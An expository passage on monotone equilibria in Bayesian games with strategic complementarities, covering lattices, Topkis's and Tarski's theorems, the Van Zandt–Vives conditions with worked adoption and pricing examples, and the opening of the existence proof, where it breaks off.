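# Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities, and how they shift with parameters

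## Bayesian games, strategic complementarity and ordered sets

A Bayesian game models several people who choose at the same time, each knowing something the others do not. In a game with strategic complementarities, a player's gain from raising their action does not fall when other players raise theirs. Firms that set prices for competing brands are often in such a game, because a price rise becomes more profitable for a firm when its rivals have raised their prices. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, find the same structure in models of bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology.

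People in such settings usually have private information as well, such as what a depositor has heard about the bank or what a firm knows about its own costs. Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, found conditions under which such a game has a greatest and a least equilibrium, and players with higher types (better news, say, or a stronger taste for the action) take higher actions in both. The result relies on order more than calculus, so actions can be discrete and payoffs can have several peaks, as long as actions, types and beliefs can be ordered. By the usual convention, "higher", "rises" and "increasing" all allow for equality.

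### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Economists describe private information with a device that goes back to John Harsanyi's work of 1967, the type. A player's type is everything the player privately knows that bears on the decision, including what it implies about the others. A firm that has sampled the oil under a mountain before bidding for the drilling rights knows its own sample, and can infer from it something about what its rivals found. A Bayesian game then consists of

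- a finite set of players $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$;
- for each player $i$, a set $A_i$ of actions and a set $T_i$ of types;
- for each player $i$, a payoff $u_i(a,t)$, which may depend on everyone's actions $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and everyone's types $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$;
- for each type $t_i$, an interim belief $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$, which is the probability distribution that player $i$ assigns to the other players' types after learning $t_i$.

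The subscript $-i$ stands for "everyone except $i$", so $t_{-i}$ is the list of the other players' types. Often all the interim beliefs come from one common prior, a single distribution $\mu$ over type profiles, by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

$$p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)=\frac{\mu(t_i,t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}}\mu(t_i,t'_{-i})}.$$

In poker the prior describes a real event, the deal, but in other games it may be a modelling device. Yildiz (2022) stresses in his MIT lecture notes, *Graduate Game Theory*, that only one type profile corresponds to the situation the analyst wants to model, and that the others are hypothetical. These hypothetical profiles express what the players think about one another, what they think the others think, and so on.

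A small adoption game makes all this concrete. Two firms decide at the same time whether to adopt a new technology ($a_i=1$) or not ($a_i=0$). A firm that does not adopt gets 0. A firm that adopts gets

$$v_i+a_j-1.2+k,$$

where $a_j$ is the rival's action and $v_i$ is the firm's own private value for the technology: 0 for type L and 0.6 for type H. One can read 1.2 as the cost of adopting and $k$ as a subsidy, the same for both firms. The rival's adoption is worth 1 to an adopter, as it might be with a shared technical standard. Each firm knows its own type only, and the common prior is

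| | Rival is H | Rival is L |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is H** | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **Firm is L** | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Each type has probability 0.5 overall. A firm of type H therefore thinks that its rival is H with probability $0.35/0.5=0.7$ and L with probability 0.3. A firm of type L thinks that its rival is H with probability 0.3 and L with probability 0.7. The types are positively correlated, so a firm that likes the technology thinks its rival probably does too.

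A strategy is a function $\sigma_i:T_i\to A_i$ that assigns an action to every type. Each firm in the adoption game has four strategies: never adopt, adopt only as H, adopt only as L, and always adopt. All except "adopt only as L" are monotone, meaning that a higher type never takes a lower action.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that every type's action is a best reply given its interim belief. In symbols, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

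$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(\sigma_i(t_i),\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(a_i,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big).$$

With a continuum of types, an integral replaces the sum, and strategies must be measurable for the integral to be defined. In the adoption game, a firm that assigns probability $q$ to its rival adopting gains $v_i+q-1.2+k$ by adopting, so in equilibrium it adopts when this gain is positive and stays out when it is negative. If the rival adopts exactly when its type is H, then $q=0.7$ for a firm of type H and $q=0.3$ for a firm of type L.

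Some authors require only that each strategy maximise the player's expected payoff before anyone learns a type. When there are finitely many types and each has positive probability, the two definitions give the same equilibria. With a continuum of types they can differ, because a single type may have probability zero, and its action then has no effect on the expected payoff computed before types are known. Any action by that type is therefore allowed. Yildiz adopts the type-by-type definition to rule out such spurious equilibria. This definition also allows each type to be treated as a separate player. The adoption game then becomes an ordinary game with no private information among four players (types H and L of each firm).

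### Ordered sets

To call one strategy "higher" than another, we need an order on strategies, which is usually only partial. A partial order on a set is a relation $\ge$ with three properties: $x\ge x$; if $x\ge y$ and $y\ge z$ then $x\ge z$; and if $x\ge y$ and $y\ge x$ then $x=y$. It may leave some pairs unranked. The standard order on lists of numbers is componentwise, meaning that $(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ge(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ when $x_m\ge y_m$ for every $m$. In the adoption game, we can write a firm's strategy as the pair (action as L, action as H). Then $(1,1)$ is above all the others and $(0,0)$ is below them, while $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are not comparable.

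The join $x\vee y$ of two elements is their least upper bound, and the meet $x\wedge y$ is their greatest lower bound. For lists of numbers, the join takes the larger entry in each place and the meet takes the smaller. A lattice is a partially ordered set that contains the join and meet of each pair of its elements. It is a complete lattice if every subset $B$ has a least upper bound $\sup B$ and a greatest lower bound $\inf B$ in the set. The four strategies above form a complete lattice, with $(0,1)\vee(1,0)=(1,1)$ and $(0,1)\wedge(1,0)=(0,0)$. The open interval $(0,1)$ is a lattice but not a complete one, because it has no greatest or least element.

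Some familiar sets fail even the first requirement. For example, the set of pairs with $x_1+x_2\le 1$ contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not their join $(1,1)$. This limits where the theory applies, because a player who must split a fixed budget among several uses faces a constraint of this shape. Yildiz points out that with three or more goods, reversing the order does not remove the problem.

A player may have several best replies, so we also need to compare sets. In the strong set order, $A\ge B$ means that for every $x\in A$ and $y\in B$, the join $x\vee y$ lies in $A$ and the meet $x\wedge y$ lies in $B$. For example, $\{1,2,3,4\}\ge\{0,1,2,3\}$. But the comparison fails if we lower every element of the second set by one half, because the join of 1 from the first set and 2.5 from the new second set is 2.5, which is not in the first set.

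Beliefs need an order too. A distribution $P$ first-order stochastically dominates a distribution $Q$ if it gives every increasing function at least as high an expected value:

$$\int h\,dP\;\ge\;\int h\,dQ\qquad\text{for every increasing } h.$$

On the real line, this means that the cumulative distribution functions satisfy $F_P(x)\le F_Q(x)$ for all $x$, so $P$ puts no more weight than $Q$ at or below any cut-off. In the adoption game, type H's interim belief about the rival dominates type L's. For any $h$ with $h(H)\ge h(L)$, the expectation of $h$ under type H's belief exceeds that under type L's by $0.4\,[h(H)-h(L)]$, which is nonnegative.

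### Complementarity in payoffs

A real-valued function $f$ on a lattice is supermodular if

$$f(x\vee y)+f(x\wedge y)\;\ge\;f(x)+f(y)\qquad\text{for all } x,y.$$

Every function of one number is supermodular, because the join and the meet of two numbers are those same two numbers, but a function of two numbers need not be. The product $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ is supermodular. Two units of either input alone produce nothing, while one unit of each produces a positive output. If a player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action, the components of that action are complements.

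The companion property links two different variables. A function $f(x,y)$ has increasing differences if the gain from raising $x$ does not fall when $y$ rises:

$$f(x',y')-f(x,y')\;\ge\;f(x',y)-f(x,y)\qquad\text{whenever } x'\ge x,\; y'\ge y.$$

A smooth function $f$ of real variables has increasing differences in $x$ and $y$ when its cross-derivative is non-negative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y\ge 0$. This condition does not restrict the second derivative in either variable alone, so $f$ need not be concave. When $y$ stands for the other players' actions, increasing differences formalizes strategic complementarity. The adoption game has this property because the gain from adopting, $v_i+a_j-1.2+k$, is 1 larger if the rival adopts. The gain is also 0.6 larger for type H than for type L, and it rises one for one with $k$.

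A function on a product of lattices is supermodular exactly when it is supermodular within each factor and has increasing differences between factors. Both properties depend on how one orders the actions. In the arms-race model of Milgrom and Roberts, two countries choose armaments over many periods. The game has the required complementarities if a "higher" strategy means a larger stock of arms in each period, but not if it means more spending on new arms in each period.

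Supermodularity also depends on how one measures payoffs. Yildiz gives a function on $\{0,1\}^2$ with $f(1,1)=3$, $f(1,0)=f(0,1)=1$ and $f(0,0)=0$. It is supermodular, since $3+0\ge 1+1$, but its square root is not, since $\sqrt3<2$. This dependence is undesirable for a choice under certainty, because the best choice is the same for $f$ and $\sqrt f$. Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon avoided it in 1994 by using weaker properties that depend only on the ranking of outcomes. But as Vives (2007) notes in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, a sum of two functions can lack these properties even if each function has them. An expected payoff is a weighted sum over the other players' types. Such sums preserve supermodularity and increasing differences, which makes these two properties much easier to work with in a theory of private information.

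### The theorems of Topkis and Tarski

Suppose that a person chooses $x$ from a lattice $S$ to maximise $f(x,y)$, where $y$ is a parameter from some partially ordered set. Write $M(y)$ for the set of maximisers. Topkis's theorem, which Donald Topkis proved in 1978, is that the maximisers rise with the parameter. If $f$ is supermodular in $x$ and has increasing differences in $(x,y)$, then

$$y'\ge y\;\Longrightarrow\;M(y')\ge M(y)$$

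in the strong set order. When $M(y)$ has a greatest and a least element, both of them rise. They do exist if $S$ is a complete lattice and $f$ is suitably continuous in $x$.

The simplest case is $f(x,y)=xy-x^2/2$ on $[0,1]$, where the cross-derivative is 1 and the maximiser is $x=y$. The theorem is more useful when no such formula is available. Suppose a monopolist with unit cost $c$ chooses a price $p$ to maximise $(p-c)D(p)$, where $D(p)$ is demand. Taking logarithms leaves the best price unchanged and turns the objective into $\log(p-c)+\log D(p)$, whose cross-derivative in $p$ and $c$ is $1/(p-c)^2>0$. So the best price rises with cost, whatever the shape of demand. The feasible prices, $p\ge c$, also shift with $c$, which the theorem allows as long as they shift upward. The parameter can also be a belief. In *Supermodular Games* (Yildiz 2024), a monopolist with zero cost does not know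 how strong demand is. If demand $D(p,\theta)$ is supermodular and increasing in its strength $\theta$, then a belief about $\theta$ that first-order stochastically dominates another leads to a higher price.

Topkis's theorem deals with one decision-maker at a time. In an equilibrium the best replies must fit one another, and for this the theory relies on a result that Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, published for quite different uses in set theory and algebra. Let $L$ be a complete lattice and let $f:L\to L$ be increasing, so that $x\ge y$ implies $f(x)\ge f(y)$. Then $f$ has at least one fixed point, a point with $f(x)=x$. It has a greatest and a least one, and they are

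$$\bar x=\sup\{x: f(x)\ge x\},\qquad \underline x=\inf\{x: f(x)\le x\}.$$

The function need not be continuous. On $[0,1]$, let $f(x)=0.2$ for $x<0.5$ and $f(x)=0.8$ for $x\ge0.5$. The fixed points are 0.2 and 0.8. An increasing function can only jump upward, so its graph cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it. If we swap the two values, the graph does jump below the diagonal, and there is no fixed point.

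Tarski also proved that the fixed points themselves form a complete lattice, though their joins in that lattice may be higher than their joins in $L$. In the set $\{(0,0),(1,0),(0,1),(2,2)\}$, for example, the least upper bound of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(2,2)$, because $(1,1)$ is missing. Anne Davis proved the converse of Tarski's existence result, that a lattice on which every increasing function has a fixed point must be complete.

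### Supermodular games with complete information

Together, Topkis's and Tarski's theorems imply that a supermodular game without private information has a greatest and a least Nash equilibrium, both in pure strategies. A game is supermodular if each player's strategies form a complete lattice and each payoff is bounded above, is suitably continuous, is supermodular in the player's own strategy, and has increasing differences between that strategy and the others'. By Topkis's theorem, each player's greatest and least best replies rise with the others' strategies. By Tarski's theorem, the greatest best replies, taken jointly, therefore have a greatest fixed point, which is the greatest Nash equilibrium. Likewise, the least equilibrium is the least fixed point of the least best replies.

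Milgrom and Roberts showed that the least and greatest equilibria bound every strategy that survives repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, as well as the other equilibria. Each round removes any strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the rivals choose from their remaining strategies. If there is only one equilibrium in pure strategies, it is therefore all that survives. In some games, the lowest and highest available strategies are themselves equilibria, so the bounds exclude nothing.

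Milgrom and Roberts also brought in a parameter. If each player's payoff has increasing differences between own strategy and a parameter $\theta$, then both the greatest and the least equilibrium rise with $\theta$. Peter Diamond's model of search, in the version that Yildiz uses for teaching, shows what this covers and what it leaves out. A large population of traders look for partners. A trader who exerts effort $a\in[0,1]$ while the others exert $\bar a$ on average gets

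$$\theta\,a\,g(\bar a)-\tfrac12a^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the value of a match and $g$ is an increasing function. The best reply is $\theta g(\bar a)$, and an equilibrium is a solution of $a=\theta g(a)$. Take $g(a)=3a^2-2a^3$, an S-shaped curve. With $\theta=0.9$ the equilibria are $0$, $2/3$ and $5/6$. With $\theta=1$ they are $0$, $1/2$ and $1$. The greatest has risen and the least has stayed put, as the theorem requires, but the middle one has fallen. The rise at the top is also larger than any single trader's direct response. If the others had stayed at $5/6$, a trader would have gone only to about 0.93; the remaining distance to 1 comes from traders responding to one another.

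In the search model, everyone gains when others search more, so all traders prefer the greatest equilibrium to the other two. Players also all prefer the greatest equilibrium in any supermodular game where each player's payoff rises with the other players' strategies.

Price competition between differentiated products is a standard example of a game with strategic complementarities. With profit $(p_i-c_i)(\theta-\alpha_ip_i+\sum_{j\ne i}b_{ij}p_j)$, the cross-derivative between a firm's price and a rival's is $b_{ij}$, which is non-negative when the products are substitutes. Competition in quantities with linear demand has a cross-derivative of $-1$, which violates complementarity under the usual order on outputs. With two firms, counting a smaller output as the "higher" strategy for one of them makes the cross-derivative positive. This doesn't work with three firms, because at least two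 of them must have their outputs ordered in the same direction, and the cross-derivative between those two stays negative.

*Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that most games have strategic complementarities if the analyst may construct the order after finding the equilibria. The property therefore predicts little by itself. It is more informative when the order has a meaning that one could have stated beforehand, as it does for prices, effort or adoption.

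### How the theory developed

The idea that one activity can raise the marginal value of another goes back at least to Francis Edgeworth in 1881. Topkis turned it into a theory of optimisation in 1978 and applied it to games in 1979. He proved that supermodular games with finite-dimensional strategies have a greatest and a least equilibrium, and gave an algorithm for finding them. Vives introduced the approach to economics in a 1985 working paper, and Vives (1990) established the existence and order structure of equilibria without the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave (roughly, single-peaked in a player's own action). His work of that period also proved that Bayesian games with very general actions and types have equilibria in pure strategies. Also in 1990, Milgrom and Roberts added bounds on what rational or learning players can do and a general theorem on how equilibria shift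 with parameters. They did not settle under what conditions higher types take higher actions in these equilibria. Van Zandt and Vives answered that question in 2007 for what became known as monotone supermodular games, which combine strategic complementarity, increasing differences between a player's own action and all types, and interim beliefs that rise with type.

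## The three conditions for behaviour to rise with type

A player of a higher type may have two reasons to take a higher action: the action may be worth more to that type, and the type may expect higher actions from the other players. Van Zandt and Vives define a monotone supermodular game so that neither reason can work in the opposite direction. It is a Bayesian game that satisfies three conditions for every player $i$:

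1. Complementary actions: the payoff $u_i$ is supermodular in the player's own action $a_i$, and has increasing differences in $a_i$ and the others' actions $a_{-i}$.
2. Complementary types: $u_i$ has increasing differences in $a_i$ and the whole type profile $t$, which includes the other players' types as well as the player's own.
3. Rising beliefs: if $t_i'\ge t_i$, then the interim belief $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i')$ first-order stochastically dominates $p_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$.

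Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, adds some regularity conditions to these. Each action set is a closed and bounded set of vectors that contains the joins and meets of its members, and payoffs are continuous in actions, measurable in types and bounded by an integrable function. Vives and Vravosinos point out that the players need no common prior. Players may disagree about how types are distributed, provided that each player's own beliefs rise with that player's type. Payoffs may also depend on something nobody observes, such as the state of demand, which Vives includes in the type profile as an extra type that belongs to no player.

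The adoption game satisfies all three conditions. A firm's gain from adopting rises with its rival's action and with its own type, and does not depend directly on the rival's type. A type H firm also puts a higher probability on facing a type H rival than a type L firm does (0.7 against 0.3).

### Why best replies rise with type

The central lemma is that if all of player $i$'s rivals use monotone strategies $\sigma_{-i}$, then player $i$'s expected payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and type.

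To prove it, take two actions $a_i'\ge a_i$ and write down the gain from choosing the higher one when the types turn out to be $(t_i,t_{-i})$:

$$g(t_i,t_{-i})=u_i\big(a_i',\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}),t_i,t_{-i}\big)-u_i\big(a_i,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}),t_i,t_{-i}\big).$$

This gain does not fall when the rivals' types rise. Higher rival types take higher actions because their strategies are monotone, and these higher actions do not lower the gain because actions are complementary. The rivals' types may also affect the payoff directly, but complementary types ensure that this effect does not lower the gain. The same condition ensures that the gain does not fall when $t_i$ rises.

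The player has to average $g$ over the rivals' types, so the expected gain is

$$G(t_i)=\int g(t_i,t_{-i})\,dp_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i).$$

The player's own type appears here twice, once in the payoff and once in the belief. Changing one at a time gives, for $t_i'\ge t_i$,

$$G(t_i')-G(t_i)=\underbrace{\int\big[g(t_i',t_{-i})-g(t_i,t_{-i})\big]dp_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i')}_{\text{direct channel}}+\underbrace{\int g(t_i,t_{-i})\,dp_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i')-\int g(t_i,t_{-i})\,dp_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)}_{\text{belief channel}}.$$

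The direct channel is non-negative because its integrand is non-negative for every $t_{-i}$. The belief channel is the difference between the expected values of the same increasing function of $t_{-i}$ under the higher and lower types' beliefs. It is also non-negative because the higher type's belief dominates. Hence $G(t_i')\ge G(t_i)$, which proves the lemma.

The expected payoff is also supermodular in $a_i$ because it is a weighted sum of functions that are supermodular in $a_i$. Topkis's theorem therefore applies, with the player's own type as the parameter. The set of best replies rises with type in the strong set order, and the greatest and least best replies are monotone strategies.

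In the adoption game with $k=0.3$, suppose the rival adopts only when its type is H. A firm of type L then gains $0+0.3-0.9=-0.6$ by adopting, and a firm of type H gains $0.6+0.7-0.9=0.4$. The difference is 1.0, of which 0.6 comes through the direct channel and 0.4 through beliefs.

The relative importance of the direct channel and the belief channel varies from game to game. When types are independent, beliefs do not change with type, so only the direct channel operates. In models where players receive signals about a shared unknown, often only the belief channel operates. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, study players whose payoffs depend on a state of the world $\omega$ and who each see a noisy signal of it. A player's signal does not enter their own payoff, so the direct channel is zero. A higher signal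 still raises the player's best reply, because it leads them to expect a higher $\omega$ and also higher signals, hence higher actions, among the others.

The lemma requires the rivals' strategies to be monotone, and its conclusion can fail if they are not. Suppose the beliefs are still 0.7 and 0.3, but the two types' values differ by only 0.1, so that a firm gains $a_j-0.5$ by adopting as L and $a_j-0.4$ as H. If the rival adopts only as L, type L expects adoption with probability 0.7 and gains 0.2, while type H expects it with probability 0.3 and loses 0.1. Adopting only as L is therefore the best reply to itself, so the game has an equilibrium in which behaviour falls with type, even though all three conditions hold. The game also has equilibria in which nobody adopts and in which everybody does. The theory guarantees monotone strategies only in the greatest and the least equilibrium,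 and any non-monotone equilibrium lies between those two.

A companion result holds the player's type fixed and varies the rivals' strategies. If every rival type raises its action, the player's gain from a higher action does not fall for any $t_{-i}$, so the average gain does not fall either, and the player's greatest and least best replies rise. This result needs only complementary actions and does not require an order on types.

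### What happens without each condition

Suppose first that a rival's adoption hurts an adopter, perhaps because the firms compete for the same customers. Let the gain from adopting be $v_i-2a_j+0.7$, with the values and the prior of the original game. Against a rival who adopts only when its type is H, type L gains $-0.6+0.7=0.1$ by adopting, and type H gains $0.6-1.4+0.7=-0.1$. Type H values the technology more, but it also expects more competition, which outweighs the higher value. So the best reply falls with type, although types are still complementary and beliefs still rise with type.

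Complementary actions also require supermodularity in a player's own action, which matters when that action has several components. For example, a firm can build a technology ($x=1$), license someone else's ($y=1$), or do both, with payoff $tx+0.5y-2xy$. The type $t$, which is 0 or 1, is the firm's skill at building. A firm with $t=0$ licenses and a firm with $t=1$ builds. Higher skill raises $x$ and lowers $y$, so the two types' choices are not comparable in the componentwise order.

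The condition of complementary types applies to the other players' types as well as the player's own. Suppose a high rival is a stronger competitor whose presence lowers an adopter's payoff by 3, whether or not that rival adopts. The rival's adoption still brings a benefit of 1, perhaps from a shared standard, and the gain is otherwise $v_i+0.7$. Actions are complementary, a player's own type raises the gain, and beliefs rise with type. But against a rival who adopts only as type H, meeting a high type rather than a low one changes the gain by $1-3=-2$. The expected gains are again 0.1 for type L and $-0.1$ for type H, because type H is more confident of meeting a high rival.

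To remove rising beliefs, keep the original payoffs with $k=0.3$ and let a high type expect a low rival:

| | Type L | Type H |
|---|---|---|
| Own value $v_i$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Probability that the rival is H | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Cost net of subsidy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain from adopting if the rival adopts only as H | 0.05 | −0.1 |

Type L adopts and type H does not. The direct channel still contributes 0.6, but the belief channel now contributes $-0.75$. These beliefs are coherent because they follow from a common prior that gives probability 19/175 to two high types, 4/175 to two low types and 76/175 to each mixed pair.

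Relabelling types does not repair the example, because the same order on types has to serve for both payoffs and beliefs. With two firms, reversing the order of one firm's types makes both firms' beliefs rise with type, but that firm's higher types then value the technology less, which violates complementary types.

A greatest and a least equilibrium still exist when beliefs do not rise with type. Yildiz shows that, with countably many types, treating each type as a separate player gives an ordinary supermodular game, whatever the beliefs. This fails with a continuum of types, because strategies must be measurable across types, so the types' actions cannot vary independently. Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, proves existence differently, treating a player's beliefs as part of the type instead of deriving them from a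 prior. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) find greatest and least equilibria in games with large populations, also without any order on types.

These equilibria need not be monotone. They are monotone in the symmetric falling-beliefs game, because nobody adopts in the least equilibrium and everybody adopts in the greatest. But suppose the first firm's values change to $-0.2$ for type L and 1 for type H. Whatever the second firm does, adoption then loses money for the first firm's type L and makes money for its type H, so the first firm adopts if its type is H and not if it is L. The second firm's only best reply is to adopt if its type is L and not if it is H. This is the game's only equilibrium, so it is both the greatest and the least, and the second firm's behaviour in it falls with type.

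### How far beliefs have to rise

In some games, behaviour can rise with type even if beliefs fall slightly. If type H in the adoption game expected a high rival with probability 0.4 and type L with probability 0.6, the belief channel would be $-0.2$ against a rival who adopts only as H. The direct channel of 0.6 would outweigh it. But for behaviour to rise with type under every payoff with complementary actions and types, beliefs must rise with type too.

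A simple betting game proves this. A set of rival types is an upper set if it contains every type above any of its members. Given an upper set $Y$, a player chooses a number $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and receives $a_i-a_i^2/2$ if the rival's type lies in $Y$, and $-a_i^2/2$ if it does not. The payoff satisfies both complementarity conditions, and the player's best choice is the probability they assign to $Y$. One belief dominates another if and only if it gives every upper set at least as high a probability. So if a higher type's belief does not dominate a lower type's, there is an upper set $Y$ for which the higher type chooses the lower action.

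In *Order on Types based on Monotone Comparative Statics*, Kunimoto and Yamashita (2018) derive an order on types from what players believe about an unknown state and about one another, rather than assuming one. In this order, called common certainty of optimism, a type is higher than another if it is more optimistic about the state, more optimistic that everyone is more optimistic about the state, and so on without end. Under regularity conditions, a higher type takes a higher action in the greatest and the least equilibrium of every supermodular game. Conversely, they construct a single game in which one type takes a higher equilibrium action than another only if it is higher in this order. If the unknown state is the type profile itself, types that Van Zandt and Vives's conditions rank are ranked the same way here.

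When a player has several rivals, the condition that beliefs rise with type restricts the joint distribution of the rivals' types. Suppose one type of a player thinks two rivals are both high or both low, with probability one half each, while another type thinks exactly one of them is high and that it is equally likely to be either. Both types give each rival separately an even chance of being high. Yet neither belief dominates the other, because the first puts more probability on both rivals being high and the second puts more on at least one being high.

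Applied work often secures rising beliefs by assuming that types are affiliated. If the prior has a density $f$ (or, with discrete types, gives each profile a probability $f$), affiliation means that

$$f(t\vee t')\,f(t\wedge t')\;\ge\;f(t)\,f(t')\qquad\text{for all type profiles } t,t',$$

so high values of one type go with high values of the others. Where $f$ is positive, this says that $\log f$ is supermodular. Independent types are affiliated, and so are jointly normal types that all have the same non-negative correlation with one another. In the original adoption game the inequality that matters is $0.35\times0.35\ge0.15\times0.15$.

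To see why affiliation is enough, take one rival whose type $t_j$ is a number, and suppose that all densities are positive. For $t_i'\ge t_i$, affiliation makes the likelihood ratio

$$r(t_j)=\frac{p_i(t_j\mid t_i')}{p_i(t_j\mid t_i)}$$

increasing in $t_j$. Its average under the lower type's belief is 1. For any increasing function $h$, the expected value of $h$ under the higher type's belief minus that under the lower type's belief is therefore the covariance of $h$ and $r$ under the lower type's belief. Two increasing functions of one variable have a non-negative covariance, so the higher type's belief dominates. The argument carries over to several rivals, because increasing functions of affiliated variables also have a non-negative covariance.

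Affiliation is stronger than necessary, as Vives notes. Let two players each have three equally likely types, with these interim beliefs:

| Own type | Rival is low | Rival is middle | Rival is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Beliefs rise with type, since the probability of a low rival falls from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.1 and the probability of a high rival rises from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.5. But the types are not affiliated, because the likelihood ratio of the middle type's beliefs to the low type's first falls and then rises. It is 0.8 for a low rival, 0.5 for a middle one and 4 for a high one. The middle type mostly expects a low or high rival, which stochastic dominance allows but affiliation rules out here.

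### Price competition with privately known costs

Two firms sell competing brands. Firm $i$ sells $12-2p_i+p_j$ units at price $p_i$ when its rival charges $p_j$, and it alone knows its unit cost $c_i$, which is 2 or 4. Its profit is

$$(p_i-c_i)(12-2p_i+p_j).$$

A firm's type is its cost. The cross-derivative of a firm's profit is 1 in its own price and its rival's price, and 2 in its own price and its own cost. The rival's cost affects the firm's profit only through the rival's price. Both complementarity conditions therefore hold. Beliefs rise with type if the costs are positively correlated, as they would be if both firms bought the same raw material. We assume each firm believes with probability 0.7 that its rival's cost equals its own.

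The lemma already implies that a firm with higher cost charges more against any rival who does the same. Linear demand lets us compute by how much. The best price is

$$p_i=3+\tfrac12c_i+\tfrac14\,\mathbb E[p_j\mid c_i].$$

In equilibrium a firm charges about 5.44 when its cost is low and 6.56 when it is high. The direct effect of a cost that is 2 higher accounts for 1.00 of the 1.11 difference. The remaining 0.11 arises because a high-cost firm expects its rival to have high costs too, and so to charge more. With independent costs this second effect disappears, and the prices are 5.50 and 6.50.

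Rising beliefs are not necessary in this example. Even if each firm were certain that its rival's cost was the opposite of its own, in equilibrium the low-cost firm would charge 5.60 and the high-cost firm 6.40. A firm passes on only a quarter of any change in the price it expects from its rival, which is too little to outweigh the direct effect of its own cost.

Firms may instead know their costs and be unsure about demand, which Amir and Lazzati offer as the typical case. If the 12 in the demand function is replaced by an unknown $\omega$ about which each firm has a private signal, the cross-derivative of profit in own price and $\omega$ is 1. If a higher signal makes a firm expect jointly higher values of $\omega$ and of its rival's signal, the firm sets a higher price.

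### Why increasing differences survive averaging

Linear demand is a favourable case. In many other demand systems, raising the rivals' prices increases the proportional gain from a higher own price, but not always the absolute gain. With complete information, an increase in the proportional gain is enough for best replies to rise, because a firm that maximises profit also maximises its logarithm. With private information, the firm maximises an average of profits, so this argument does not apply.

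Single crossing is the weakest of the usual properties. It requires that if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one for some type, it is also at least as good for every higher type, and likewise for "strictly better". Only the sign of the gain from the higher action matters, whereas increasing differences require the gain itself not to fall as type rises. Suppose a player must decide whether to act, and two states are equally likely whatever the player's type. In the bad state, acting yields $-2$ for both types. In the good state, it yields 4 for the low type and 1 for the high type. Single crossing holds in each state because the gain has the same sign for both types. But the average gain is 1 for the low type and $-0.5$ for the high type, so only the low type acts. Increasing differences rule out this case because the gain in the good state falls from 4 to 1. If the gain did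 not fall with type in either state, its average would not fall either. Existence results that rely on single crossing therefore need it to hold for the expected payoff.

A positive payoff is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular. Products preserve this property, but sums in general do not. Consider a firm that can set a low or a high price, with the following profits:

| | Rival's price is low | Rival's price is middle | Rival's price is high |
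|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sets the low price | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm sets the high price | 0.9 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

The ratio of the second row to the first rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 1.03, so profit is log-supermodular. If the firm knew its rival's price, it would set the high price only against a high one. Suppose the firm's low type thinks the rival's price is equally likely to be low or high. This type earns 5.6 on average from the high price and 5.5 from the low one, so it sets the high price. The firm's high type has a more favourable belief, that the rival's price is equally likely to be middle or high. It earns 9.9 on average from the high price and 10 from the low one, so it sets the low price. When the rival's price rises from low to middle, the firm loses a smaller proportion of its profit by setting the high price, but that profit is ten times as large.

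Affiliation would exclude this pair of beliefs, but the theory would still fail. Suppose a firm has a single type and faces a rival who is equally likely to have low or high costs, and who charges the low price when its costs are low and the high price when they are high. If the rival's low-cost type raises its price to the middle level, the averages change as before, and the firm's best price drops from high to low. Tarski's theorem no longer applies to the best replies, because they no longer rise with the rivals' strategies.

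## The greatest and the least equilibrium, and how they are found

Suppose each player's best reply rises with the player's own type and with the rivals' strategies. If all players start from their highest or lowest possible strategies and repeatedly best-respond to one another, their strategies can only move in one direction. Van Zandt and Vives use this to prove that every monotone supermodular game has a greatest and a least Bayesian Nash equilibrium, both in pure strategies that are monotone in type. If $\bar\sigma$ is the greatest equilibrium and $\sigma$ is any other, then $\bar\sigma_i(t_i)\ge\sigma_i(t_i)$ for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$. The least equilibrium $\underline\sigma$ lies below all others in the same sense. Actions and types may have several dimensions, and types may be discrete or continuous.

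The proof also gives a way to compute the greatest equilibrium. Every type starts at its highest action, the players repeatedly switch to their greatest best replies, and play converges to the greatest equilibrium. Economists call such a process Cournot tâtonnement.

### The proof

Let $\bar\beta_i(\sigma_{-i})$ be player $i$'s greatest best reply to $\sigma_{-i}$, the strategy in which each type takes the greatest of its optimal actions. (We assume for now that this strategy is measurable.) Let $\bar\beta(\sigma)$ be the profile of all players' greatest best replies. Start from the profile $\sigma^0$ in which every type of every player takes the highest available action, and define

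$$\sigma^{r+1}=\bar\beta(\sigma^r),\qquad r=0,1,2,\dots$$

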